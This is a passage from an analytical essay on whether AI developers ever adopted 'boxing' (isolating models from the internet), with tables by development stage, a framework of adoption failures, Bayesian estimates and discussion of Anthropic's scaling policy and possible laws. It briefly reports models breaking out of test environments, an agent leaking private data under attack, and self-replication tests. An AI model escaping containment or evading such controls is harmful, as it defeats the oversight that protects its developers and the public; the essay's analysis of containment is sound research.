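The table sorts these measures by how much they burdened the developer. Some placements are debatable because the companies did not grade their measures this way. "Not found" means none of the documents named above describes such a measure, though a company could have used one without publishing it.

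| Stage | Light containment | Medium containment | Heavy containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Partly adopted: Anthropic kept computer-use training offline, but Nakano and colleagues trained WebGPT on the live web | Not found: the cut in cluster traffic that Fortune reported appears to have come later | Not found: If Anyone Builds It describes training on internet-connected computers |
| Testing | Partly adopted: some tests were meant to be offline, but Axios reported an environment left online | Partly adopted: Anthropic ran hacking tests on dedicated infrastructure | Not found: The Next Web reported tests in which models reached the internet |
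| Internal use | Partly adopted: Anthropic held a 24-hour review before wide use of one model | Partly adopted: Anthropic limited outgoing data to protect model weights | Not found: Anthropic described far-reaching access as routine |
| Public release | Adopted: OpenAI and Anthropic ran model-written code in sandboxes | Partly adopted: OpenAI kept Codex offline at first, then made access optional | Not found: OpenAI gave its agent a browser and access to email |

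The published evidence shows no heavy containment at any stage, which supports the premise that developers did not adopt boxing, if boxing means a sealed machine with a gatekeeper. The premise is false if boxing includes any software sandbox, because OpenAI and Anthropic routinely sandboxed the code that their public products ran.

Light containment was patchier in training, testing and internal use than in products. Babcock and colleagues recommended nearly the reverse, since they wanted containers for development and testing. One likely explanation is that a sandbox around a product protects customers' data and the company's servers from attackers, which a company would want even if it didn't worry about the AI's motives. Another is that companies publish more about their products than about their laboratories, so some of the gap may not be real.

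None of these documents records a developer announcing boxing as a policy and then withdrawing it. Codex comes closest, because OpenAI first blocked all internet access and then relaxed the block within three weeks. But the block covered only one product, and even after the change, access stayed off unless a user turned it on. Anthropic's change of mind about internal access was broader, but the company described what it would have refused a year earlier, not a rule it had published.

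The nearest thing to a public principle is the WebGPT researchers' view that the burden of proof for giving models web access should rise with the models' capabilities. They set no threshold and did not say who would judge the proof, so it is hard to show that OpenAI broke this principle. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent for misuse and attacks far more extensively than it had tested WebGPT. But it released the agent even though the agent's model, without its other defences, failed to resist a third of the attempts to make it fetch and leak private data.

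## Whether a restriction nobody adopted can count as a failed restriction

No published document from before mid-2026 shows a developer keeping a powerful model on a sealed machine with a gatekeeper. People who call AI boxing a failed restriction are using "failed" loosely. A restriction can end up having no effect in at least four ways, and each is evidence about something different.

### Four ways for a restriction to come to nothing

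Suppose the people of a village want a 20 mph speed limit on their main road. If the council never sets one, that is non-adoption. If it sets one and lifts it two years later, that is abandonment. If drivers ignore the signs, that is a breach. If every driver keeps to 20 but the accidents continue because a blind corner was causing them, that is ineffectiveness.

Non-adoption is some evidence about the council's incentives. The council either thought the limit was not worth the trouble or never considered one. The villagers do not learn whether the police could have enforced a limit or whether it would have prevented accidents. Abandonment is better evidence about incentives, because the council had experienced the limit's drawbacks, but it is poor evidence about design, since councils sometimes lift limits that work. A breach shows that enforcement was weak, though the limit might have saved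 lives if drivers had obeyed it. Only ineffectiveness exposes a flaw in the idea itself, and the villagers can observe it only if the council sets the limit, keeps it and gets drivers to comply.

Researchers who study how new ideas spread draw the first of these distinctions. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, Rogers (2003) defines rejection as a decision not to adopt an innovation, and discontinuance as a decision to reject it after adopting it. The book opens with a health campaign in Los Molinas, a Peruvian village of 200 families. Over two years, a health worker visited every home several times, and 21 families at least 15 times each, but persuaded only 11 of the village's families to boil their drinking water. Local custom reserved boiled water for the sick. Rogers calls this "Diffusion That Failed", and the campaign did fail, but boiling water kills germs regardless of how many families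 adopt the practice.

Scurvy is a more striking example because the navy eventually adopted the cure. In 1601 the English captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the sailors on one of his four ships. They stayed healthy, while 110 of the 278 men on the other ships had died by the halfway point of the voyage. The naval physician James Lind cured scurvy patients with citrus fruit in 1747, but the British Navy did not adopt citrus until 1795, when, in Rogers's account, scurvy immediately disappeared from its ships. Anyone who had concluded in 1790, from nearly two centuries of non-adoption, that citrus did not work or that the navy would soon drop it once adopted would have been wrong.

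Unlike with lemon juice, much of the benefit of boxing would go to people outside the company that paid for it. The navy was wrong about its own interests, but a company that refused to box its AI might not be.

*Beyond Adoption* (Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues, 2017) presents a framework for health technologies that lists non-adoption and abandonment as separate problems. One example of non-adoption is a web portal meant to help relatives organize someone's care, which fewer than five families ever actively used. In one example of abandonment, a clinic for pregnant women with diabetes tried video appointments but gave them up, as they fitted badly with visits in which a patient saw several clinicians and brought her own paper notes. Two other services in the study, for young adults with diabetes and for cancer surgery, were by then holding about 20% of their follow-up appointments by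 video. So even abandonment may reveal more about one setting than about the technology.

An organization can adopt a measure on paper and hardly carry it out. Greenhalgh and colleagues also cite an audit in Norway, where 75% of hospitals had adopted remote consultations in principle, but fewer than 1% of outpatient consultations in the participating specialties were remote in 2013.

The sociologist Edward Suchman, in *Evaluative Research* (1967), distinguished two ways a social programme can fail: programme failure, in which staff do not properly carry out the plan, and theory failure, in which they carry it out but it does not have the intended effect. An evaluator who looks only at the poor results may blame the theory when nobody put it into practice. Non-adoption is the extreme case of programme failure, because there is no practice to evaluate.

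### Where boxing belongs

Nobody adopted heavy containment at any stage, from training to public release. It is less clear that anyone rejected it in Rogers's sense, which requires a decision. The WebGPT researchers came close to such a decision when they weighed the danger of web access and went ahead, but they were deciding about a weak prototype. Outcomes for lighter measures varied, as the table shows.

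| Measure | Stage | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed machine with a gatekeeper (heavy) | Every stage | Non-adoption |
| No internet access for OpenAI's Codex agent (light) | Public release | Partial abandonment after 18 days |
| Offline tests of hacking ability (light) | Testing | Adopted, but not always carried out |
| Restrictions on what Claude Cowork could send out (light) | Public release | Ineffective against one attack |
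| Test environments that models broke out of in 2026 | Testing | Breach |

The tests of hacking ability resemble the Norwegian hospitals because, where an environment stayed online by mistake, the model had no barrier to break. Cowork's barrier, by contrast, worked as intended and still let documents out, so the fault was in its design.

At least one company had also made light containment an official safeguard. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists sandboxing in training, evaluations and internal deployments among its protections. "Boxing failed" may therefore mean that developers never tried it, loosened it, neglected it, designed it badly or saw a model break it, depending on the grade of containment and the stage at which it applies.

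### Proposals that wait for a condition

Some proposals belong in none of the four classes because the conditions for applying them have not yet arisen. A town's flood plan, for example, may require everyone to leave when the river passes five metres. Nobody leaves while the river is at two metres, but that does not mean that anyone has refused, dropped or broken the plan, or that it has proved useless.

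Much of the advice about isolating AI was conditional in this way. Babcock and colleagues thought an untrusted AGI should not hold two-way conversations once it passed some level of intelligence, and that people should handle even its log files with great care once it passed a still higher level.

People can use "not yet" to put off a conditional proposal forever, especially if nobody has said how to tell when the condition holds. Altman never said where the checkpoint for air-gapped computers was. Anthropic did write its conditions down. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research, which a model can meet either by being able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or by doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026, revised it in July, and admitted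 that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated in an investor filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A safety document dated the day before had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

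Babcock and colleagues made going beyond light containment conditional on a system having demonstrated that it can improve itself. A company that expects its models to double the pace of AI research is close to meeting that condition, if it hasn't already met it. The defence that stronger isolation is not needed yet is therefore much weaker at the end of 2026 than it was when OpenAI launched its plugins in 2023. If developers still don't use stronger isolation once the condition clearly holds, that will be non-adoption in the full sense.

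Anthropic's own plans for the threshold do not amount to boxing. The company intends to log all critical AI development, use AI to search the logs for threats, and fund ambitious security research. It lists restrictions on what AI systems can do inside a company separately, as recommendations for the whole industry, and does not commit to following them alone.

### GPT-2, a restriction that its makers lifted

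OpenAI adopted a restriction on a language model in February 2019. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, it announced GPT-2, which could write several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI withheld the full model because people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam, and it published a much smaller version instead. It called this an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised only to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

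In May OpenAI released a larger version and said it was now following a "staged release", publishing bigger versions at intervals while it and its partners studied possible misuse. It released another version in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), on 5 November. By then it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI never promised to withhold the model for good. In February it refused to release the model, with no end date, and the main change came in May, when it set a gradual release schedule. People often remember this as a company calling a model too dangerous to release and then releasing it anyway, but what OpenAI wrote was milder. OpenAI did adopt a restriction and later drop it, which is abandonment in form, but it was closer to completing a restriction than to giving up on it partway.

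The episode does provide some evidence about enforcement. In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University released a model of the same size, trained by following OpenAI's published description. After that, OpenAI could no longer keep such a model from the public by withholding its own. The episode provides little evidence about whether the restriction worked, because GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. It is also only loosely related to boxing, since OpenAI was controlling who could have the model, not what the model could access.

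### The changing promises of the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic made a firmer promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy of September 2023 as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety measures kept the risks acceptable. The policy required Anthropic to introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of ability, for instance in helping to make biological weapons. The table lists the main changes since then, as Anthropic described them in version 3.4 and in its announcement of version 3.0.

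| Version | Loosened or dropped | Added or tightened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full evaluations every six months, not three; one automatic trigger for stricter safeguards became a prompt for more testing | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | A threshold for AI that helps state weapons programmes |
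| 2.2, May 2025 | Protection of model weights against sophisticated insiders | Nothing major |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The promise to keep risks acceptable whatever rivals do | Regular risk reports, public safety goals, some outside review |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing major | Power for a trust that helps govern Anthropic to request outside reviews |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Full risk reports for all staff with regular clearance; now for at least 200 employees | A duty to disclose redactions |

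Some of the loosening is easy to defend. Anthropic extended the testing interval after finishing one round three days late, arguing that this would avoid rushed work. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. Both lapses were minor breaches. The May 2025 change looks worse, because Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month it first put the standard into effect. Anthropic replied that the danger in question came more from users bypassing a model's safeguards than from the few employees who might be able to steal the model.

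In February 2026 Anthropic gave up the central promise. It reasoned that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. When it published the new version, Anthropic (2026) added that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had passed a threshold, that the US federal government had made little progress on AI safety, and that one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if every rival with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched.

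This was abandonment, although Anthropic put something else in its place. The survey *Understanding Post-Adoption Behavior in the Context of Online Services* separates users who leave because they have found a replacement from those who leave because they are disenchanted. Anthropic did some of both, since it had lost faith in fixed thresholds and in acting alone, and it had a replacement that was more open but less binding. GovAI, a research organization, gave the change a qualified welcome in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It judged honesty about constraints better than commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

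Anthropic dropped the promise before it had to make the largest sacrifices. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while less careful rivals went ahead, had "not yet arisen". It kept the safeguards that had already been triggered. The filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons took effect in May 2025, and version 3.4 still commits Anthropic to maintaining them. Anthropic described their cost as reasonable.

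Later that year Anthropic voluntarily did what it had declined to promise. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company would delay the first phase of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to develop better safeguards, and that OpenAI had taken a similar step. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argued for slowing down and for laws to limit the pace. A six-week delay is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a long one, but it shows that a company can restrain itself after dropping a formal promise to do so.

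This policy is better evidence than boxing that voluntary restrictions on AI fail. Anthropic made a public promise, kept it in force for about 29 months and then withdrew its central part, partly because of competition. The case is much weaker evidence against legal restrictions, because Anthropic's complaint was that the promise did not bind its rivals, and a law could bind them.

### "Never been tried"

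Someone could accept all these distinctions and still think we are judging boxing too leniently. An abandoned restriction at least does something for a while, as when OpenAI's staged release gave researchers nine months to study GPT-2. Heavy containment of frontier models has never protected anyone. Companies chose usefulness and profit over it before anybody could test it, which looks like the most complete failure possible. Companies also tend to adopt the restrictions that burden them least, so if we judge only the adopted ones, we leave out those that met the most resistance and get too optimistic a picture.

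The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made a similar point as a joke when OpenAI introduced WebGPT. Another commenter had suggested that people who talk about boxing should admit that the organizations likely to build AGI don't do it. Gwern replied that they would then have to admit that boxing was always irrelevant, and added that true AI boxing, comrade, "has just never been tried". This parodies the claim that communism has not failed because no country has ever truly practised it. The same excuse can be made for any idea, however badly it has worked. Gwern also had a serious reason for thinking boxing irrelevant, which was that owners gain by letting an AI act instead of only advise. Sotala and Yampolskiy give much the same reason.

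Many governments set out to practise communism, and its defenders later disowned the results. The comparison with boxing fails on this point because no developer is on record as having set out to box a frontier model, so boxing's defenders have no results to disown.

For a restriction to protect anyone, a developer must adopt it, keep it and prevent breaches, and it must also work. The chance of all this happening is a product of four probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given that":

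P(protection) = P(adopted) × P(kept | adopted) × P(unbroken | kept) × P(effective | unbroken)

The non-adoption of heavy containment is discouraging evidence about the first term. It provides no observations of the other three, because each describes what happens after adoption. Gwern could fairly answer that the pressures that stop a company from adopting a rule would also make it drop the rule, and sometimes they would. But an organisation that is reluctant to adopt something may still keep it once adopted, as the British Navy did with citrus. People may also accept something and then give it up. In one of the programmes that Greenhalgh and colleagues studied, seven of the 11 people eligible for GPS tracking agreed to it, but only three were still using it at the end of the 18-month study.

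Much of the opposing view still holds despite this answer. Nobody should count on companies to volunteer for heavy containment of products they want to sell. Neither defenders nor critics of boxing can use "never been tried" as evidence of whether it would have worked. Gwern's side is also right that the restrictions companies adopted are a poor guide to the ones they refused.

Even if non-adoption counts as failure, it does not show that restrictions on AI fail to last, because a restriction has to be adopted before it can last. It is even weaker evidence about laws, because legislatures decide whether to adopt them. A company's refusal to adopt a rule voluntarily is a good reason to expect it to lobby against a law imposing that rule, but it is poor evidence of how long the law would last once passed.

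## How far the absence of boxing should move belief

A company's choice not to use one restriction is some evidence about how it will treat other restrictions. The strength of that evidence depends mostly on how dangerous the company thought its systems were, as a short calculation shows.

### A calculation with two hypotheses

We can compare two hypotheses about the companies that build the most capable AI. H1 is that they will refuse burdensome restrictions even on systems they know to be dangerous. H0 is that they will accept such restrictions once the danger is plain. Companies differ, and most probably fall somewhere in between, but using only two hypotheses keeps the arithmetic simple. We observe that developers did not heavily contain the models of 2021 to 2025.

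An observation supports H1 only if it was more likely under H1 than under H0. Suppose someone wonders whether a neighbour refuses to carry umbrellas. Seeing her leave home without one in heavy rain is good evidence that she does, but seeing it under a clear sky is almost no evidence, because people who like umbrellas do the same. The likelihood ratio measures this difference by dividing the probability of the observation if H1 is true by its probability if H0 is true. A ratio of 1 means the observation should not change anyone's mind.

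Bayes's rule turns the ratio into a change of belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, which here means the probability of H1 divided by the probability of H0:

odds of H1 afterwards = odds of H1 beforehand × likelihood ratio

The probabilities below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. A starting belief of 50% in each hypothesis gives odds of 1. Developers who refuse burdensome restrictions would almost never box a model, so the absence of boxing gets a probability of 0.98 under H1. Developers who accept restrictions once the danger is plain would also rarely box a model that seemed harmless, so it gets a probability of 0.90 under H0. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.09. The new odds are therefore also 1.09, which raises belief in H1 from 50% to 52%.

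Now suppose developers had thought these models dangerous. Under H0 they would probably have isolated them, so the probability of no boxing might fall to 0.30. It would not fall to zero, because they might have chosen another costly restriction. The ratio becomes about 3.27, and belief in H1 rises to about 77%.

Outsiders can't be sure what developers thought. Let q be the chance that developers considered their models dangerous, and assume it is the same under both hypotheses. Then:

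P(no boxing | H0) = 0.30 × q + 0.90 × (1 − q)

| Chance that developers thought the models dangerous (q) | P(no boxing given H0) | Likelihood ratio | Belief in H1, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 1.09 | 52% |
| 10% | 0.84 | 1.17 | 54% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 1.63 | 62% |
| 100% | 0.30 | 3.27 | 77% |

A ratio of 1.09 hardly moves anyone, whatever they believed at the start. Someone who was already 80% confident of H1 ends at 81%.

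The launches of WebGPT, Bing, the ChatGPT plugins, Claude's computer use and ChatGPT agent were not independent observations. If developers went without a box each time because the model seemed harmless, the later launches add little evidence to the first. Five independent observations with a likelihood ratio of 1.09 each would raise belief in H1 from 50% to about 60%, so these five launches should raise it by less.

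### How dangerous developers thought their models were

For most of this period, developers described their models as too weak to pose the dangers that boxing is meant to prevent. When OpenAI introduced WebGPT, it wrote that the model did not appear "anywhere near capable enough" to exploit its web access dangerously. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources on its own. In preliminary tests, it was ineffective at this. The testers could not train the model further for the task and did not have the final version, so the result was reassuring but not conclusive. Anthropic likewise judged in 2024 that its computer-using model did not need the stricter protections the company reserved for catastrophic risks.

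Companies benefit from calling their products harmless, so their word alone should not settle whether they are. But in WebGPT's case, a severe critic agreed with them. The critic thought that training language models by trial and error on the internet was about the worst direction the field could take, but did not think that connecting GPT-3 to the internet was risky at its current level of ability, and worried instead about what would follow.

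A safety researcher who discussed the risks with OpenAI's WebGPT team early on recalled telling them that the case for danger seemed very weak. The researcher believed that the project probably would not have gone ahead if the case had been strong, which is what H0 predicts. But the researcher had only indirect knowledge of how OpenAI made decisions and thought this project was unusually responsive to such arguments. The researcher feared that in other cases OpenAI was fairly likely to do risky things despite good arguments against them. The testimony therefore supports H0 for the WebGPT team and gives some support to H1 for the wider company.

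OpenAI later wrote a rule for more dangerous models. According to the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), it could deploy only models whose risk it scored as "medium" or below after safeguards, and could continue developing only those at "high" or below. We would expect such a rule if H0 were true, but it is weak evidence because a company that would refuse to halt deployment or development when the time came could also write it.

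ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, is the hardest release to reconcile with the view that developers saw no danger. OpenAI released it despite a precautionary "High" rating in biology and chemistry. The release did not clearly break the 2024 rule, which applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, while the 2025 rating described the model's capability. But OpenAI did not isolate the agent, which "always has the ability to browse the internet."

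The agent's release without a box would be stronger evidence for H1 if boxing had been the obvious remedy. But a model can give a novice much of the help needed to cause biological harm through an ordinary chat window, so cutting off its web access would leave most of the problem unsolved. Filters on dangerous requests address the problem more directly. A developer that took the danger seriously could reasonably have chosen filters, so the release was quite likely under H0 too.

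The first two rows of the table therefore fit most of the period best. The evidence for a low q is good for 2021 to 2024 and weaker for 2025.

### Four reasons to go without a box

Developers might have done without boxing because they thought it unnecessary or ineffective, because nobody demanded it, or because it cost too much. These explanations can all be partly true of the same company, but only the last bears directly on H1.

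If developers sincerely believed their models were safe without boxing, their decision not to box them is about equally likely under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio stays close to 1. This weakens the inference to H1, but it does not show that developers will recognize danger in time. A company that profits from a connected model has a reason to underrate the danger, and it may go on thinking a box unnecessary after outsiders have become alarmed. Under H0, developers will accept restrictions once the danger is plain to them, but that is little reassurance if they are the last to see it.

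The inference is also weaker because hardly anyone had pressed a particular company to keep a product offline. A company that never faced such a demand never refused one, and it might have agreed if its customers, its insurers or a government had insisted. H0 allows for companies that act only when others make the danger plain to them, even if such companies can fairly be criticized for needing to be asked.

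Some developers also doubted that boxing would work. In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, Jacob Hilton, who jointly led the WebGPT project, answered the worry that projects like this would let AI "out of the box". He argued that as AI becomes more capable, it needs less access to the outside world to do harm. Mild restrictions on access therefore add little safety, he concluded, and restrictions severe enough to matter hinder research so much that they are hard to justify.

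The safety researcher who had talked to the WebGPT team went further, arguing that an AI smart enough to cause a catastrophe with web access could very likely cause one without it. People who believed that isolation made such an AI much safer would be in an unstable position, because a single leak could be disastrous. The researcher would rather use a less intelligent model with more freedom than a more intelligent one in a box. The researcher also doubted that safety should depend on restraining an AI that wanted to harm its makers, and thought that developers who could not build an AI that would behave well when unobserved should not build one.

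Someone who rejects a restriction as useless might still accept an equally burdensome one that works. To the extent that developers shared these doubts, their failure to use boxes was likely under H0 too. The doubts are convenient for people who want to connect their models, which is a reason for suspicion, but safety researchers with no product to sell had raised similar doubts for two decades.

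The remaining consideration is cost. WebGPT's critic thought Hilton had drawn the wrong conclusion from his own premise. If even a little access lets a capable model do great harm, developers have a reason to restrict access severely, and the critic expected the attitude that "the cost is too high" to lead to disaster. The critic also disputed the premise, because partial restrictions might help earlier, for example by making it harder for an AI to learn how the outside world works or how to manipulate people.

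The critic was right that Hilton's argument depended partly on cost, but this is only weak evidence for H1 because Hilton was weighing the cost of isolation against the danger of a weak system. People who won't pay for flood insurance on a hilltop may still pay for it beside a river. Strong evidence for H1 would be a developer that recognized a serious danger, believed that isolation would reduce it, and still refused because of the expense. Hilton instead favoured evaluating the risks "carefully and conservatively" before each piece of research and adding suitable monitoring. He also thought developers should think hard before training models on tasks that require real side effects.

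Products have since moved towards that line. ChatGPT agent can complete purchases, but that does not show whether OpenAI trained the agent on real transactions or how carefully the company considered the matter first.

### Millidge's change of mind

The AI researcher Beren Millidge explicitly drew the inference from non-use in a blog post in February 2023, the month Microsoft launched the new Bing. He had been more optimistic about boxing than most people on LessWrong. He thought a box might prevent an AI from rapidly improving itself, and that researchers could use it to test ways of making the AI safe in simulation, under close monitoring. They could also layer many independent safeguards. Even a superintelligence is not omniscient, and the researchers would know far more about the safeguards than it did, so it would struggle to anticipate and defeat them all.

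Millidge abandoned this hope because he stopped believing that people would use boxing well, or even try to. He had not changed his mind about any of the technical arguments. He wrote that a sensible species would not rush to give internet access to a powerful technology it barely understood, but Microsoft and OpenAI had already done so by putting what seemed to be GPT-4 into Bing. Free software such as LangChain let anyone give a language model tools and a web connection, and open models were at most a year or two behind the best. He concluded that by the time developers built AGI, they would deploy it to the internet immediately by default, and would probably connect it even during training and let it make any requests.

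This is a large update from one product launch, and the calculation above suggests that it is too large if Microsoft thought Bing harmless. But Millidge's argument depends less on the models being dangerous than on his belief that the companies did not understand what their models could do. A careful developer might isolate a model just because it was poorly understood, and Babcock and colleagues wanted containers for testing for much the same reason. If careful developers would have boxed such a model 30% of the time, the probability of no boxing under H0 falls to 0.70, and belief in H1 rises from 50% to about 58%, which is a noticeable change but well short of Millidge's confidence.

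His points about open models and competition do not depend on how dangerous Bing seemed. They support the earlier forecast that boxing would not be universal, since anyone with a few graphics processors could connect a capable model to the internet. But that forecast differs from H1 and could be true even if every leading company would isolate a system it knew was dangerous.

### Sleepwalk bias

Millidge extrapolated from systems that frightened few people to systems that might frighten nearly everyone. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Schubert (2016) gave a reason to distrust such forecasts. He argued that people who predict disasters often underestimate how much others will do to avoid them. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to head off a revolution, and the Y2K problem, when computers that stored years as two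 digits risked failing in 2000.

Schubert suggested two causes. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. The other is that people confuse predictions with warnings, which describe what will happen if nobody acts. A forecaster may even prefer to predict disaster outright, because a warning that begins "if nobody acts" may not alarm people who know that somebody probably will. If the prediction then moves people to act, their actions help make it false.

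During Covid, people responded to visible danger. Lukas Gloor had overestimated how much worse countries without lockdowns would do because he had not allowed for people voluntarily staying home once hospitals filled up. Someone watching those same people in restaurants in 2019 would have learned very little about what they would do in spring 2020. Bing may be a similarly poor guide to how companies would treat a model that had visibly done serious harm.

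Schubert did not claim that people always wake up in time. He listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely, and several of them fit AI uncomfortably well:

- The catastrophe arrives too fast for people to react.
- People cannot easily see whether it is coming. Schubert gave the 2008 financial crisis as an example, and "possibly AGI".
- The danger is visible but less pressing than people's immediate concerns, as with climate change.
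- Conflict gets in the way, or each party hopes that others will bear the cost.
- The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

Competition between AI companies is a clear example of the fourth condition, since a company that isolates its models bears all the disadvantages but shares the benefit with everyone. The second condition is perhaps more serious, because H0 predicts restraint only once the danger is clear, and it may not become clear until a catastrophe happens.

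Readers of the post also pointed to disasters that people could have prevented but did not, including the First World War, which followed a crisis of more than a month, and the loss of life on the *Titanic*, which took over two and a half hours to sink. Another reader wanted a representative sample of predictions and warnings, since anyone can pick examples to suit either side, but Schubert had none. He replied to the counterexamples that he was claiming only that people expect sleepwalking more often than it happens. That is plausible, but without a sample nobody can say how large the bias is.

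Sleepwalk bias is therefore a reason to give H0 a reasonable prior probability and to be wary of extrapolating directly from Bing to AGI. It is not a reason to relax, since Schubert added that optimistic predictions may be self-defeating too, because people who expect others to deal with a danger may do less about it themselves.

### The habit of release

The pessimist can reasonably reply that even if every early release was harmless, a long series of them may create a culture that companies cannot easily reverse. By the time a model is dangerous, customers will depend on connected AI, investors will expect a new model every few months, and engineers will have built their systems assuming that models are online.

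This argument concerns what the decision to connect WebGPT to the internet caused, while the calculation concerned what it was evidence for. A teenager who smokes a first cigarette without knowing the risks has not shown what he would do if he knew them, but the cigarette may make it harder for him to stop once he does. Similarly, connecting WebGPT to the internet may have shown almost nothing about whether OpenAI would restrain a dangerous model, while making OpenAI slightly less likely to do so. If so, the decision itself made H1 more probable, and its likelihood ratio would not include that effect. The pessimist needs separate evidence that the habit formed and that it is hard to break.

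Restrictions on AI could plausibly fail in several ways. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected advanced AI to become harder and harder to replace as people came to rely on it, even if it stopped serving them. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, the spread of AI through email and office software already creates far too many interactions for people to monitor effectively. WebGPT's critic thought the research would mainly draw more people into connecting language models to browsers.

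Hilton considered a version of the argument in which AI can, for a period, do serious damage but not yet escape from a sandbox. Sandboxes would be worth using then, but earlier precedents might have discouraged people from using them. He did not find this persuasive, though he said he would be interested in a better version. He thought, as Anthropic did when it released computer use, that early work would reveal problems while the stakes were low. He added that this work could set good precedents and teach developers to evaluate risks before taking them.

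A company can get better at noticing danger while becoming more dependent on the products that create it. Hilton's answer is strongest when engineers can fix a problem and keep the product, as they often can with prompt injection. It is weaker when the right response is to disconnect the model, because improving connected products gives a company no practice at giving them up.

The history of AI research offers some evidence that release habits can change before any model has caused a catastrophe. Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence* draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021. Researchers routinely shared models and code openly and were expected to do so, but worries about harm led some to try other arrangements. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and offered its successor, GPT-3, through a platform it controlled, and AI conferences introduced ethics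 requirements for the papers they published.

These changes were fairly easy for a company to accept. OpenAI could charge for access to GPT-3 through its platform, so keeping the model to itself was also good business. Disconnecting a popular product would mean losing money. The episode is evidence that a release culture can change, but it doesn't show whether companies would change it at great expense.

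*Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* quotes OpenAI's 2023 plan, which said the company would "significantly change" its plans if the balance of risks from deployment shifted. OpenAI would judge for itself when that had happened. Developers' actions in 2026, when their models broke out of test environments, are a better test of the argument from habit than anything they wrote in 2023.

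### From voluntary practice to law

Suppose someone has now settled on a degree of belief in H1 and wants to forecast whether legal restrictions on AI will fail. "Fail" here covers all four kinds of failure, from non-adoption to ineffectiveness. The forecast is an average over the two hypotheses, weighted by how likely each one is:

P(law fails) = P(law fails | H1) × P(H1) + P(law fails | H0) × P(H0)

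For illustration, suppose legal restrictions fail with a probability of 0.6 if H1 is true and 0.3 if H0 is true. Someone who gives each hypothesis a 50% chance would forecast a 45% chance of failure. If the developers of 2021 to 2025 thought their models harmless, the absence of boxing raises belief in H1 to 52% and the forecast to about 46%. If they thought their models dangerous, belief in H1 rises to 77%, but the forecast rises only to about 53%.

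The effect shrinks at this step because H1 is a claim about what companies do voluntarily, and laws can succeed or fail under either hypothesis. With these numbers, each extra percentage point of belief in H1 adds only 0.3 of a point to the forecast. Even someone who became certain of H1 would move only from 45% to 60%. A much bigger effect would require assuming that laws nearly always fail when companies dislike them and nearly always succeed otherwise.

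We have good reasons not to assume that restrictions on AI would fail just because developers haven't adopted boxing voluntarily. Few people would voluntarily send the government a third of their income, but most pay their income tax. Their reluctance to donate is a poor guide to whether they will comply, because they know that others have to pay too and that they may face a fine or prison if they don't.

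A law on AI would change the developers' choice in similar ways. It would bind rivals as well as the careful company, which addresses Schubert's fourth condition, in which each party hopes that others will bear the burden. Penalties would give even a company indifferent to the danger a reason to comply. And people who profit from the answer would no longer be the only ones deciding what counts as dangerous.

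Many of the pressures on developers can still affect lawmakers and enforcers, however. A company that doesn't want to isolate its models can lobby against the bill, ask for exemptions, or argue that foreign rivals will win. The last argument has some force, since a national law does not bind companies abroad, and governments compete with one another much as companies do. Voters who rely on connected AI may also object to losing it. If release has become a habit, it will influence legislators too.

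A regulator can easily see whether a public product has a web browser, but it may depend on the company to learn what a model can reach during training or internal use. The law also has to say which systems it covers. Sotala and Yampolskiy reported Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt's argument that no clear line divides narrow AI from AGI, and that governments were unlikely to regulate something so hard to define, with such obvious economic benefits, because of speculative long-term risks. A government could also respond to public alarm with a law that is popular and durable but aimed at the wrong danger. Companies might then obey it fully and the harm could still happen, but that outcome would have little to do with H1.

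If companies refuse to restrict themselves, legal restrictions might even become more likely. Legislators have a stronger reason to require companies to isolate dangerous systems when companies clearly will not do so on their own, whereas a company that restrains itself can argue that no law is needed. This effect would narrow the gap between the 0.6 and the 0.3. If the two figures were equal, a change in belief about H1 would not change the forecast for legal restrictions.

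## How the choice of comparison cases changes the answer

The 0.6 and 0.3 in the last calculation were invented. A careful forecaster would rather estimate such figures from past restrictions, but would have to decide which restrictions are similar enough to count. The chosen cases are called a reference class, and different classes can give very different rates.

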